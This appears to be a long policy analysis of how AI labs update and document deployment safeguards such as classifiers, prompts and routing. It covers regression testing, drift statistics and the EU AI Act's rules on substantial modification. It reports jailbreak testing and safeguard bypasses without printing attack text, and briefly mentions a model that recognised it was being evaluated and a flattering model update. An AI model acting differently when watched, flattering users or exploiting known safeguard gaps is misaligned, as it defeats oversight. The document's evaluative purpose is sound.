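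OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has an internal Safety Advisory Group review a Safeguards Report. As the Future of Life Institute describes it, this report sets out how severe harm could occur, the measures against it, how well those measures work and what risk remains. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees both. The framework also requires a new assessment if a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model means the existing report no longer reasonably applies. Its examples are large changes, such as publishing the weights. A small adjustment to a filter would probably not require a new assessment, and a series of small adjustments might not either.

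The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body within the company reviews the case before general release. Staff may update the case and the safeguards afterwards if monitoring gives them reason to. The framework does not name an officer who must sign off.

None of these versions requires a named person to sign off each time staff loosen a classifier. The companies may well require this internally, since software teams usually have somebody review a change. But an outsider cannot learn from the framework who approved Fable 5's new biology policy.

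None of these three laboratories has publicly described a production safeguard that rewrites its rules or retrains itself and then puts the changes into effect without human approval. LiSA, written mostly by researchers at Google, ran only on simulated traffic.

Anthropic's classifier updates appear to be partly automated. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 plan to update the classifiers regularly with data from monitoring, reported attacks and testing, and to retrain them rapidly when someone finds a new way past them. Under the plan, human reviewers handle difficult cases. Anthropic also trained Fable 5's cyber classifier on attacks generated by an automated system. It keeps business customers' traffic with the model for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false alarms. The company therefore has the feedback and some of the systems that a self-updating safeguard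 needs. It is unclear from these documents whether a person approves every new version.

### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to publish a page or two with each trained model, giving its version and date, its intended uses, the data used to train and test it, and its results for different groups of people. One of their sample cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, listed error rates by age and gender at a decision threshold of 0.5. Another compared two versions of a filter for toxic comments.

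The original model card design had a place for a threshold and a version number, which a reader needs when a safeguard changes. It was also meant for a model with one fairly narrow job. A person could read the card, check the version number and reasonably expect the model to behave as described.

A system card covers much more. The one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was 319 pages long at launch, as Willison noted, and it includes tests of the weights, the app's prompt, the classifiers and the switch to a weaker model. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, but the policy does not require a new one when only the safeguards change. In the card, Anthropic acknowledges that it updates prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from models, and it calls Fable 5's results for harmful requests "a point-in-time snapshot as of early June 2026".

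### Sorting the claims in one card

Anthropic usually makes clear whether it tested Mythos 5 or Fable 5, so readers can separate claims about weights from claims about a configuration. The table below does this for some of the main claims. "Weights" here means that Anthropic ran the test without its deployment safeguards. Even those results depend partly on the test software.

| Claim in the card | What Anthropic tested | What the claim is about | What has changed or could change |
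|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote a working exploit in 88 per cent of attempts on Firefox | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Weights | Only new weights |
| It gave harmless responses to 97 per cent of single harmful requests | Mythos 5, no safeguards or system prompt | Weights | Only new weights |
| It refused 90 per cent of malicious coding requests | Mythos 5 with the system prompt and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Weights and a prompt | Any edit to that prompt or the tools |
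| It responded appropriately in 96 per cent of conversations about self-harm | Fable 5 with a near-final version of the app's prompt | Configuration | Any edit to the prompt |
| An automated attacker completed 5 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks | Fable 5 with its launch classifiers | Configuration | New cyber classifier on July 1 |
| Fable 5 is about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.8 | Inferred from how consistently the classifiers blocked the tests | Configuration, including the fallback model | New cyber classifier; any change of fallback model |
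| The risk from new biological weapons is low | Capability tests, combined with an assessment of the safeguards | Both | Narrower biology classifier in August |

The results that show how much damage the model could help someone do are mostly about its weights, while many of those that should reassure the public about Fable 5 are about its configuration, because Anthropic added the safeguards to contain the model's abilities. The reassuring figures are therefore more likely to go out of date. There are exceptions, such as the 97 per cent in the table, which comes from training alone.

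In the model card, Anthropic describes the group of tests that includes the Claude Code one as measuring the model itself, independent of safeguards added at deployment. But it also says it ran the Claude Code test with the standard Claude Code prompt. The 90 per cent result therefore applies to the model's weights under that prompt, and anyone who edits the prompt would need to repeat the test.

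Some claims are about models whose weights and configuration both differed from those released. Anthropic's expert tests on biological weapons mostly used an earlier version of the model with its safety training removed. The company expected the final model to have similar abilities but did not compare the two directly. In a public competition, about 100,000 attempts to break the cyber safeguards produced only two successes, both on simpler tasks, but the participants were attacking Opus 4.8 behind similar defences. These are sensible ways to test a product before it is final, but the results are only indirect evidence about what customers received.

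A safeguard can also change without anyone editing it. Anthropic's apps block requests that the company considers too risky for Fable 5 and send them to the most recent Opus model. That was Opus 4.8 in June, but by August blocked biology questions were going to Opus 5. To know how safe that is, a reader also needs the system card for Opus 5.

A prompt can make a model's responses safer but also lead it to refuse more legitimate requests, and a single figure can hide this trade-off. With the app's prompt and Fable 5's classifiers, the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests rose from 96.9 to 98.5 per cent, but refusals of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects also rose, from 0.01 to 0.49 per cent. If Anthropic later shortened the prompt to reduce refusals, both figures might change.

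### Keeping the record up to date

The simplest remedy is a dated addendum. Anthropic's card, for example, opens with a change log. The June 11 entry records that the company had changed the safeguard against building rival AI, and lists the passages it had revised as a result. One was in the assessment of whether the model might undermine research at other AI companies. Anthropic had to check that assessment because its argument relied partly on the safeguard.

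The log also has weaknesses. Anthropic replaced its original description of the hidden safeguard, so readers now have to find the exact wording through bloggers or an old copy. The log mixes important entries with corrections to spelling and formatting, and readers have to work out which entries correct the document and which record changes to the product. On June 25, for example, Anthropic corrected the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed assessment, while the June 11 entry records a change to the product. Anthropic announced the July and August changes to the classifiers in separate posts on its website.

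The company keeps a better history of its safety framework. Anthropic (2026) listed all eight versions up to May 2026 with their effective dates and provided marked-up copies showing every edit for four of them. Doing the same for a classifier would be harder because nobody can read its weights, but the written rules used to train it are ordinary text.

Publishing system prompts makes one layer of a model's safety policy easier to check. Anyone with the prompt and access to the model can repeat a test such as the one on self-harm, and can compare two dated versions line by line. But a published prompt is useful only if it is the one in use, as xAI's experience with Grok showed. Anthropic also does not publish the versions it uses for some kinds of chat, and readers can learn nothing about classifiers from a prompt.

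Version identifiers help identify a model's weights. A customer can log that an answer came from "claude-fable-5", the name developers use to call the model. But between June and August, that name was used with at least two cyber classifiers and two biology classifiers, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have different names although their weights are the same. When a classifier blocks a request through the API, Anthropic returns a category for the refusal and, if the customer has set up automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers, also records the switch. This information about individual requests would be more useful if it included the classifier's version number, as Uber's records do for its own policies.

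A fingerprint of the active policy could cover every layer at once. Software can pass a file of any length through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. A company could compute

F = H(k, m, p, c, t, r),

where H is the hash function, m identifies the weights, p is the system prompt, c is the classifier with its written rules, t is the set of thresholds and r is the routing rules. The remaining term, k, is a random value that the company picks for each version and keeps secret. Without it, an outsider who guessed the wording of a short prompt could check the guess by computing the hash. The company would attach F to every answer and save the files and k together. If an investigator later asked which rules had been in force, the company would hand over the files,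 and the investigator could recompute F to check that they matched.

One precedent for this method is the "system fingerprint" that OpenAI added to its API in 2023 so that developers could tell when changes to its servers might alter the model's output, although OpenAI did not present it as a record of safety policy. A single fingerprint shows only that something has changed, but separate fingerprints for the prompt, the classifier and the other layers would show which layer changed.

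A prompt that includes today's date would produce a new fingerprint every day, so the company should hash the template without the date. A safeguard whose memory changes after every task would produce a new fingerprint each time, and each would be useful only if the operator had kept a copy of the matching memory. A company could also attach the fingerprint of a strict policy while running a lax one, and an auditor would need some access to the servers to detect this.

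### Whether disclosure helps attackers

The main objection to publishing these records is that people who want to misuse a model would also read them. Anthropic made a similar argument when it explained the hidden safeguard, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it. A visible safeguard therefore has to be more robust than an invisible one, which for now means making it broader and blocking more harmless requests. Anthropic still decided that it had made the wrong choice and that users should know which safeguards apply to them.

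This is a real cost, and more secrecy would have spared some users from mistaken refusals. But the episode also supports disclosure. Users could not detect the hidden safeguard from the answers they received. They learned of it from Anthropic's system card, and their complaints led the company to change it. In Bovens's terms, the card gave a forum the information it needed, although this forum was an informal crowd of researchers and journalists who could not compel an answer.

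Security engineers have long held that a system should remain secure even if an attacker knows its design, as long as a key stays secret. This rule fits safety classifiers imperfectly because they have no key. An attacker benefits from knowing exactly where the line between allowed and blocked requests falls, and the rules, thresholds and training examples all help to locate it, so companies have good reason to withhold them.

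Much of what customers and investigators need is less sensitive, such as the date of a change, the layer that changed, whether the policy became stricter or looser, which tests the company repeated and who approved the change. An attacker might learn from a dated entry that an old trick probably no longer works, but could find that out in minutes by trying it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, spent a few hours with Fable 5's cyber safeguards to develop a method that got answers to single harmful questions. Extending the method to some tasks with several steps took about two more days, and it still did not reliably complete long ones. The institute warned against using these times to compare different models' safeguards, but they suggest that skilled attackers can learn a great deal by experiment without a change log.

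The usual way to handle sensitive details is to disclose them confidentially. Anthropic promised in June to give US government partners early access to new models and their safeguards, and to share the safeguards it builds after a serious bypass for testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, had already tested the cyber safeguards from before and after the suspension. Anthropic reported that the centre's researchers considered both sets extremely strong. In Europe, providers of the most capable models must also report to the EU's AI Office.

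Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviewers, who would see Risk Reports with few or no redactions and publish their opinion, including on whether the redactions were justified. A review is required only if a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version omits information that matters for assessing risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one at other times. Anthropic also shares the full reports with at least 200 of its employees, who can object if the public version is misleading.

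Confidential disclosure works well when it goes to a regulator with the staff and powers to use it, but it does little for a customer. The software company in the hypothetical hiring case needs to know that a classifier changed and when, because that could explain why some CVs from laboratory scientists suddenly began to fail. It does not need the laboratory's list of forbidden biology questions. Publishing the date and a fingerprint of the change, while making the underlying files available to a regulator, would meet both needs with little risk to security.

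## What pre-release tests still show once a safeguard has changed

When the software company in the hypothetical hiring case learns that the laboratory has replaced a classifier, it must decide which of the laboratory's published test results it can still rely on. Each result describes the configuration that was tested, so none strictly describes the new one. Results from tests run with the old classifier switched off still apply almost fully, while those from tests run with it on lose most of their value.

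### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what a model can do when nothing stops it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from one such test of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The test used Zero Energy, a company network that AISI simulated with fairly strong security and no planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. If the runs were independent, its true success rate on this network is above 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

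For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and it warns in the abstract that the results do not reflect public deployment. In another exercise with seven models, AISI also gave the models internet access to match a capable human attacker's conditions.

The Zero Energy test used no filters, so its result would stand even if OpenAI replaced every filter it has. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less durable findings than its successes, because the same weights might do more with better tools or instructions.

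OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of both the model's capabilities and its safeguards by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. With the production classifiers off, a pre-release version of Astra scored 57.8 per cent on VCT, a virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. SecureBio then tested a version with safeguards on a mixture of harmless requests and requests that the system should refuse. It allowed 95.3 per cent of the harmless requests, down from 99 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 82.9 per cent of the others, up from 66.2 per cent for Sol, so the share that got through roughly halved, to 17 per cent. That 17 per cent is not a rate of dangerous answers, because answers that are not refusals can differ a lot in risk, as SecureBio noted when it assessed Sol.

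If OpenAI changed the rules its monitors apply, the virology score would still hold, but somebody would have to measure both safeguard figures again, and they could change a lot. For example, OpenAI offers vetted security professionals a more permissive setting called Daybreak Blue. In one test that asked for working demonstrations of software exploits, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks under standard access and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue.

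Refusal training complicates the distinction because this safeguard is stored in the weights. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests use prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A new filter would not change the model's own tendency to refuse. But OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter set of refusals, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky, so it can apply different policies to different users without changing the weights.

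### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a laboratory attacks a safeguarded system 3,000 times and no attack succeeds. If each independent attack has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The laboratory can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that attacks of this kind succeed against this configuration at most about 0.1 per cent of the time. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives the approximate upper limit.

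The upper bound holds only if the attempts are independent, and in practice they often aren't. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, writes six paraphrases of each test question but treats the question, not the paraphrase, as the independent unit. If the 3,000 attacks were 500 attacks in six wordings each, and all six wordings always succeeded or failed together, the upper bound would be 0.6 per cent. The bound does not cover attackers who study the system and adapt, because they are not a random sample.

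On their own, the 3,000 attempts put no upper bound on the failure rate of the next configuration. An engineer who deletes one rule could raise the success rate of some attack from zero to 100 per cent. To say anything about the new version, the laboratory needs evidence that connects it to the old one. *RADE* (2026), a framework for routing and escalation in language-model systems, suggests measuring how often consecutive versions treat the same request differently:

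D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)].

Here gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t gives request x, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. If the new version wrongly answers a request, either the old version did too or the outcome changed, so the new failure rate cannot exceed the old one plus D. If the laboratory ran both versions on another 3,000 independent attacks and found no differences, it could put the new failure rate below about 0.2 per cent. Its confidence would fall to 90 per cent, because either the bound on the old failure rate or the bound on D might be wrong.

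Calculating D takes little work because it doesn't require knowing the right answer to a request. But the laboratory has to measure it on the same kinds of attack as before, because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic and a change that affected only attacks would barely alter D there. When a request is answered both before and after the change, D also misses any difference in what the answers contain, so *RADE* recommends scoring the content separately.

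### How small losses add up

Most companies that update a safeguard regularly will want a gate, a test that each update must pass before release. If a gate wrongly passes 5 per cent of harmful updates, the chance that it lets through at least one of 20 independent harmful updates is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the gate could pass only about one harmful update in 390.

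Twenty harmful updates would be a lot for a company that revises its filter twice a year. A fast automated pipeline such as Sangfor's could more plausibly produce that many, although there is no sign that any of Sangfor's updates was harmful overall. The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If the gate's tests contain nothing in Portuguese, it will probably pass every update that damages the filter in Portuguese.

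Release gates usually allow a small drop in score, because scores vary from one run to the next. If the gate allows a drop of 0.5 percentage points from the previous version, a filter could lose half a point in each of 12 monthly updates and pass every time. It would end the year 6 points worse, for example catching 91 per cent of harmful requests instead of 97. If the company compared each version with the original, the second update would fail, because it would be a full point below the original.

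A fall of half a percentage point is also hard to detect. If a filter catches 95 per cent of harmful requests, the company would need roughly 24,000 harmful test cases for each version, using separate samples, to have a four-in-five chance of noticing such a fall with a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm. If it ran both versions on the same cases and their results differed on only one in 100, about 2,500 cases would be enough. Kaplan uses paired comparisons of this kind and, when a test shows no change, reports how large a change the test could have missed. A company that reports only "no significant decline" may have run too few cases to detect one.

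A fixed baseline limits gradual decline, but it becomes outdated. Sangfor's March filter was already weak on gambling, so a promise never to do worse than that version would offer little protection on that subject. Old attacks may also disappear while the gate still requires good scores on them, and it could then block an update that does slightly worse on those attacks but stops a current one. Companies also sometimes change the policy on purpose. When Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August, the new rules allowed questions that the old ones had blocked. A test using the old labels would have counted each answer to those questions as a failure.

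The sensible compromise is to run both comparisons and change the baseline only by a recorded decision in which a named person gives the reason. Device makers that want the US Food and Drug Administration to approve future changes in advance must likewise set out how they will test them. The company also has to keep the old system and the old test working, which is easy to neglect. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that readers generally should not compare the card's scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets have changed. The card's figures for older models may also come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI launched.

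### Test methods and their gaps

A regression suite is a fixed collection of cases that a company runs against every new version. OpenAI reran known jailbreaks against Astra with its safeguards on and found no material regressions. In the same round of testing, OpenAI also searched for new techniques, found further jailbreaks that extracted help with developing exploits, and added defences against them. The regression suite could not have found these jailbreaks because it contained only known attacks. *RADE* therefore pairs a permanent set of cases with a fresh set that testers draw from changed conditions at each update.

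The choice of test cases can also make the newest version look better by comparison. OpenAI built one fixed test set from prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. The company acknowledges that those earlier models were bound to score badly on it.

Held-out tests check whether an update works beyond the examples its makers used. For half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI used an attacker model that had contributed nothing to Astra's training data. But a held-out test becomes less informative with repeated use. Each time staff or an automatic process revises an update because it failed the test, the next draft reflects some information about the test. After many attempts, a pass may mean only that the update handles those particular cases. A self-updating safeguard could reach that point much faster than a team that releases two versions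 a year.

The model may also recognise a test and behave differently than it would with real users. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. Holding back the test cases does not prevent this if they still look like tests.

Shadow running, as at Uber, uses real messages instead of artificial cases. But serious misuse is rare. If one message in 10,000 is a harmful request of the relevant kind, the company has to process 30 million messages to see 3,000 of them, and somebody still has to identify them. Users never see the shadow version's refusals, so the company also doesn't learn how people will respond to them, for example by rephrasing a request until it works.

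A staged release shows how people respond to a new version by giving it to a small share of users first. It catches common faults that somebody is measuring, but OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update passed such a trial. Rare harms may not occur at all in a small trial group, and slow ones, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, may take longer to appear than the trial lasts.

Automatic rollback restores the previous version when some measurement crosses a limit, so it catches only the failures that push the measurement past that limit. A sudden rise in refusals is easy to detect, but if a filter starts letting harmful requests through, the only sign may be a drop in complaints, which looks like an improvement.

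Rollback can also create a configuration that nobody has tested. OpenAI trains and tunes separate classifiers for each model to monitor its internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. If a company with model-specific classifiers restored last month's classifier but kept this month's model, neither month's test results would apply. A safe rollback restores the whole configuration, which requires the company to have saved it.

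The most thorough method is to repeat the full release evaluation periodically, with new attacks and outside testers. This can reveal a gradual decline that a series of small comparisons misses. It also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated attacks on Astra took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, not counting the models that wrote the attacks. If the safeguard updates daily, a full evaluation every three months examines about one version in 90.

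Chen and colleagues argue that a one-time score is the wrong measure for a system that keeps learning, because it cannot show whether the system happened to block an attack or somebody removed the fault. They want testers to let the learning resume after a repair and check whether the fault comes back. A company could also run full evaluations after specified events instead of on fixed dates. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, propose three kinds of trigger for disclosing or retesting a change: a change in the system's capabilities, a measured drift in its behaviour, or a change to one of its components. If a safeguard changes every day, the component trigger would fire constantly unless it had a minimum size, but losses from changes below that size could still add up.

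### Evidence that deployed systems drift

In the best-known study of drift, now dated, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, and reported large changes on several tasks. As Kaplan notes, they also measured how often a single version gave a different answer when asked the same question again, and found rates of 2.8 and 7.0 per cent. A difference between versions has to exceed this background variation to count as drift.

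In a 2026 study, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. According to Kaplan, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. This is good evidence that a system can change substantially while its name stays the same. It does not show whether OpenAI had changed the weights, a prompt or a filter, and Kirgis and colleagues do not state how small a difference their method could reliably detect.

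Changes between named releases are easier to measure. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded against eight releases from four families of models that accept both text and images. Between the two rounds of testing, the rate rose by 8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT models and 10 per cent for Anthropic's Claude models, although Claude remained the least harmful family by the study's main measure. It fell by 7 per cent for Pixtral, which remained the riskiest, and by 5 per cent for Qwen. The GPT figure combines an 18 per cent rise on prompts with images and a 4 per cent fall on text alone, so a customer who tested only text would have concluded that the models had become safer. Customers can see a new release coming, but it may not refuse everything the old one did.

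Kaplan deliberately caused drift in two small models with public weights to find out how well tests detect it. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. Kaplan trained both on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all, then looked for changes in other behaviour, such as seeking more resources than a task required. Harmful advice caused a much larger shift than correct advice. In a preliminary run, individual traits changed but an overall score across seven traits did not.

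With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90 per cent of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, even though the weights were the same. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model could pass its safety test in one setting and fail in the cheaper setting that customers get. The models were small and Kaplan caused the drift on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in commercial products. It does show that any record of the configuration should include the reasoning setting.

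Kaplan also runs a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model, so any difference between them is noise. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) also measured background variation, repeating each prompt 20 or 30 times on two models. It discarded every run that ended in a refusal, which makes it less useful for judging safeguards, where a change from answering to refusing is often what matters.

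There is less evidence about safeguards than about models. Sangfor, unusually, has published scores for successive versions of a filter in live use. Ming and colleagues report that the filter's general screening changed little overall, but this is one company's account of its own product. Most other filters could be changing more or less than this without anyone outside the companies responsible for them knowing.

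### Whether outside evaluators can get a fixed version

An evaluator can independently check any of this only if the version under test does not change. Abraham and Bucknall examined public information from nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered identifiers, seven publish numerical safety results, and five document how customers can stay on a fixed version. Only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times.

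None of the nine companies published enough for an outsider to trace an API response to the safety evaluation of the model version that produced it. This finding is more reliable than the companies' individual scores, because the researchers looked for counterexamples whenever all nine companies scored zero on a question. The individual scores came from a single rater, whose evidence the co-author then checked. The researchers also found that six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or forbid some competitive uses, in ways that may discourage independent testing. They propose legal protection for testing in the public interest.

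Even a fixed model identifier usually covers only the weights, as Fable 5's did, which limits how well customers can protect themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) advises companies that build on someone else's model to test each update automatically and block any that fails until a person has reviewed it. That works if the customer can stay on the old version in the meantime. If the provider replaces a filter on its own servers, the customer can detect the change but cannot block it.

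Selected testers get much better access. AISI can test models with their safeguards off. OpenAI gave four private companies a special API that showed which stage of Astra's defences had blocked an attack, and none of them found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI chose these companies, and it fixed weaknesses as testers reported them. The fixes are good for users, but they may mean that early and late attacks were tested against different configurations. SecureBio's virology score came from a pre-release version.

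Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model and test it for years, which is partly why careful work such as Kaplan's uses these models. For closed systems, a provider would have to preserve each complete configuration and let approved testers call it after customers had switched to a newer version. Investigators could also use that copy to replay a harmful exchange. Security and computing power are bigger obstacles than storage. Old safeguards have known weaknesses, so the provider would have to control access tightly, and running retired versions of a large model takes computing power the provider could otherwise sell.

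A self-updating safeguard has to stop learning during a test. Otherwise it learns from the tester's attacks, which might improve it or teach it something false, and 3,000 attempts may be spread over several versions, with too few against any one of them to support the 0.1 per cent bound. Testing a frozen copy solves this, but the result then describes that copy, while the one customers use continues to change.

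## When a changed safeguard counts as a new system under the EU AI Act

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. The assessment covers the system as it is at that point and any later changes the provider has planned for. If someone then makes a "substantial modification", the Act treats the result as a new system, which needs a new assessment.

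Whether a changed safeguard has this effect depends on five questions:

1. Is the system high-risk? If it isn't, the Act does not require a conformity assessment before or after the change.
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment? If so, the change is not substantial.
3. If not, does the change affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose? A change that does neither is not substantial.
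4. Does the system continue to learn after sale? Changes that come from this learning are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.
5. Who made the change? Another party that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system.

### The timetable

No company has to answer these questions yet. The EU planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026, but postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

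Sources give different dates for when the EU adopted this regulation. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated in October 2026, gives May 29, 2026. According to the official text, the Parliament voted on June 16, the Council of member states made its decision on June 29, and the regulation was signed on July 8. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 and took effect on July 27.

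Companies still lack much of the guidance they need to prepare. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that it meets the matching legal requirements, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards the Commission requested for high-risk AI, on quality management. The Commission must also issue guidelines on substantial modification. Its AI Office was still preparing them in June, according to CERRE, and the Commission does not appear to have published a draft by early December. The draft guidelines it released on May 19 cover which systems are high-risk, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026).

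An exemption for older systems raises a similar question. If a provider lawfully put the first unit on the market before the rules start to apply, it can keep selling the same model without following them until it significantly changes the design. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.) The preamble to the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an older system may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act in which its provider could plan for changes. A routine update to a self-updating filter might therefore end the exemption, although the same update would have no legal effect on a system whose provider had planned for it. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid large changes, even ones that improve their safeguards.

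### Whether the screening service is high-risk

The hypothetical CV-screening service is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. A provider can exempt a listed system that performs only a minor task, such as preparing material for a human assessment, unless the system profiles people. Rating applicants from their CVs is profiling, so the provider cannot exempt this service.

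Once the software company builds the filter into the service, the filter becomes part of a high-risk system, even though it is not a hiring system on its own. Any change to the filter is then also a change to that system.

A safeguard can also help to keep a system out of the high-risk category. Suppose the laboratory sells a general-purpose assistant, tells customers not to use it to select employees and sets it to refuse such requests. A customer that gets around the refusals and builds a tool for ranking CVs has given the assistant a high-risk purpose, and becomes the provider of the resulting system. As CERRE points out, this is true even if nobody changes the technology. It is much less clear whether a company has changed the assistant's purpose when its personnel staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates, but nobody decided to deploy it for recruitment. The European Commission's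 *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) concern this stage of the analysis, but they are a consultation draft.

### What makes a modification substantial

In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that is "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose the provider assessed. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

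The screening service's filter helps meet several of these requirements. It reduces the risk of discrimination by keeping sensitive details out of the recommendations, and it contributes to cybersecurity by catching hidden instructions in CVs. Changing only the filter can therefore affect whether the whole system complies.

The meaning of "affect" is less clear. It could cover any change in how well the system meets a requirement, even an improvement, or only a change that might leave the system non-compliant. The Act's preamble gives some support to the broader reading. *Recital 128*, as reproduced by the European Commission, calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance. Its examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture, neither of which necessarily makes a system less safe. But the preamble only guides interpretation of the articles, and under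 Article 3(23) the change must actually affect compliance.

Other EU product law supports the narrow reading. The Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 handbook on product rules, treats a modified product as new if three conditions are met: its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee; the hazard has changed or the risk has increased; and someone is supplying the product or putting it into service. Software updates count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. So a filter update whose only effect was to catch more hidden instructions would not make the service a new product.

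The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital components, has almost the same two triggers as the AI Act. Its preamble excludes security updates that reduce risk and do not change the product's purpose. The factors in the Commission's draft guidance, as CERRE summarises it, were whether an update opens new routes of attack, makes new attacks possible or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. The Commission published final, non-binding guidance on July 27, 2026, and its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* lists substantial modification among the subjects covered.

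The comparison works well for hidden instructions, which are a kind of attack. It is less useful for discrimination, because a filter can treat applicants unfairly without an attacker. Preventing attacks can also conflict with preventing discrimination. A stricter filter against hidden text might reject more CVs with unusual formatting, including some from applicants who use assistive software. A security engineer would call that update an improvement, but it could still affect compliance with the AI Act.

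Daniel Schnurr, who wrote the CERRE paper, recommends that the Commission publish general criteria and examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications. The suggested criteria include new functions that create new or greater risks, and significant changes in performance, bias or robustness. The paper also lists the layers where such changes occur: the model, the rest of the system, the safeguards, and the organisation's oversight arrangements. Its examples of safeguard changes are reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails and altered safety thresholds, any of which could be a substantial modification but would not automatically count as one.

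Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently need an outside assessor, so the software company, as the provider, assesses its own hiring service and makes the first decision on whether a later change requires a new assessment. A national market surveillance authority can disagree afterwards. If one company had made both the model and the hiring service, the EU's AI Office would generally supervise the service instead.

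When a modified product needs a new assessment, the Blue Guide allows manufacturers to reuse tests and documents for aspects the modification did not affect. But even a short assessment could take longer than Sangfor's pipeline takes to produce a new filter, so a provider with a fast-changing safeguard has a strong reason to cover future changes in the first assessment.

### Systems that keep learning

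Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* has a separate rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, at the first conformity assessment, and included them in the technical documentation. The preamble adds that the provider must also have assessed them.

This rule fits some safeguards better than others. The preamble describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", as LiSA does when it rewrites its rules from users' reports. At Uber, a reviewer approves each new policy, so a similar filter in a high-risk system would fall under the ordinary test. Sangfor's design is harder to classify because staff confirm each threat and software does most of the rest.

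A regulator or court would probably reject the argument that a provider does not need Article 43(4) because it foresaw that its filter would learn. If that were enough under Article 3(23), nothing the filter learns could be a substantial modification, and the duty to determine and document the changes would be pointless.

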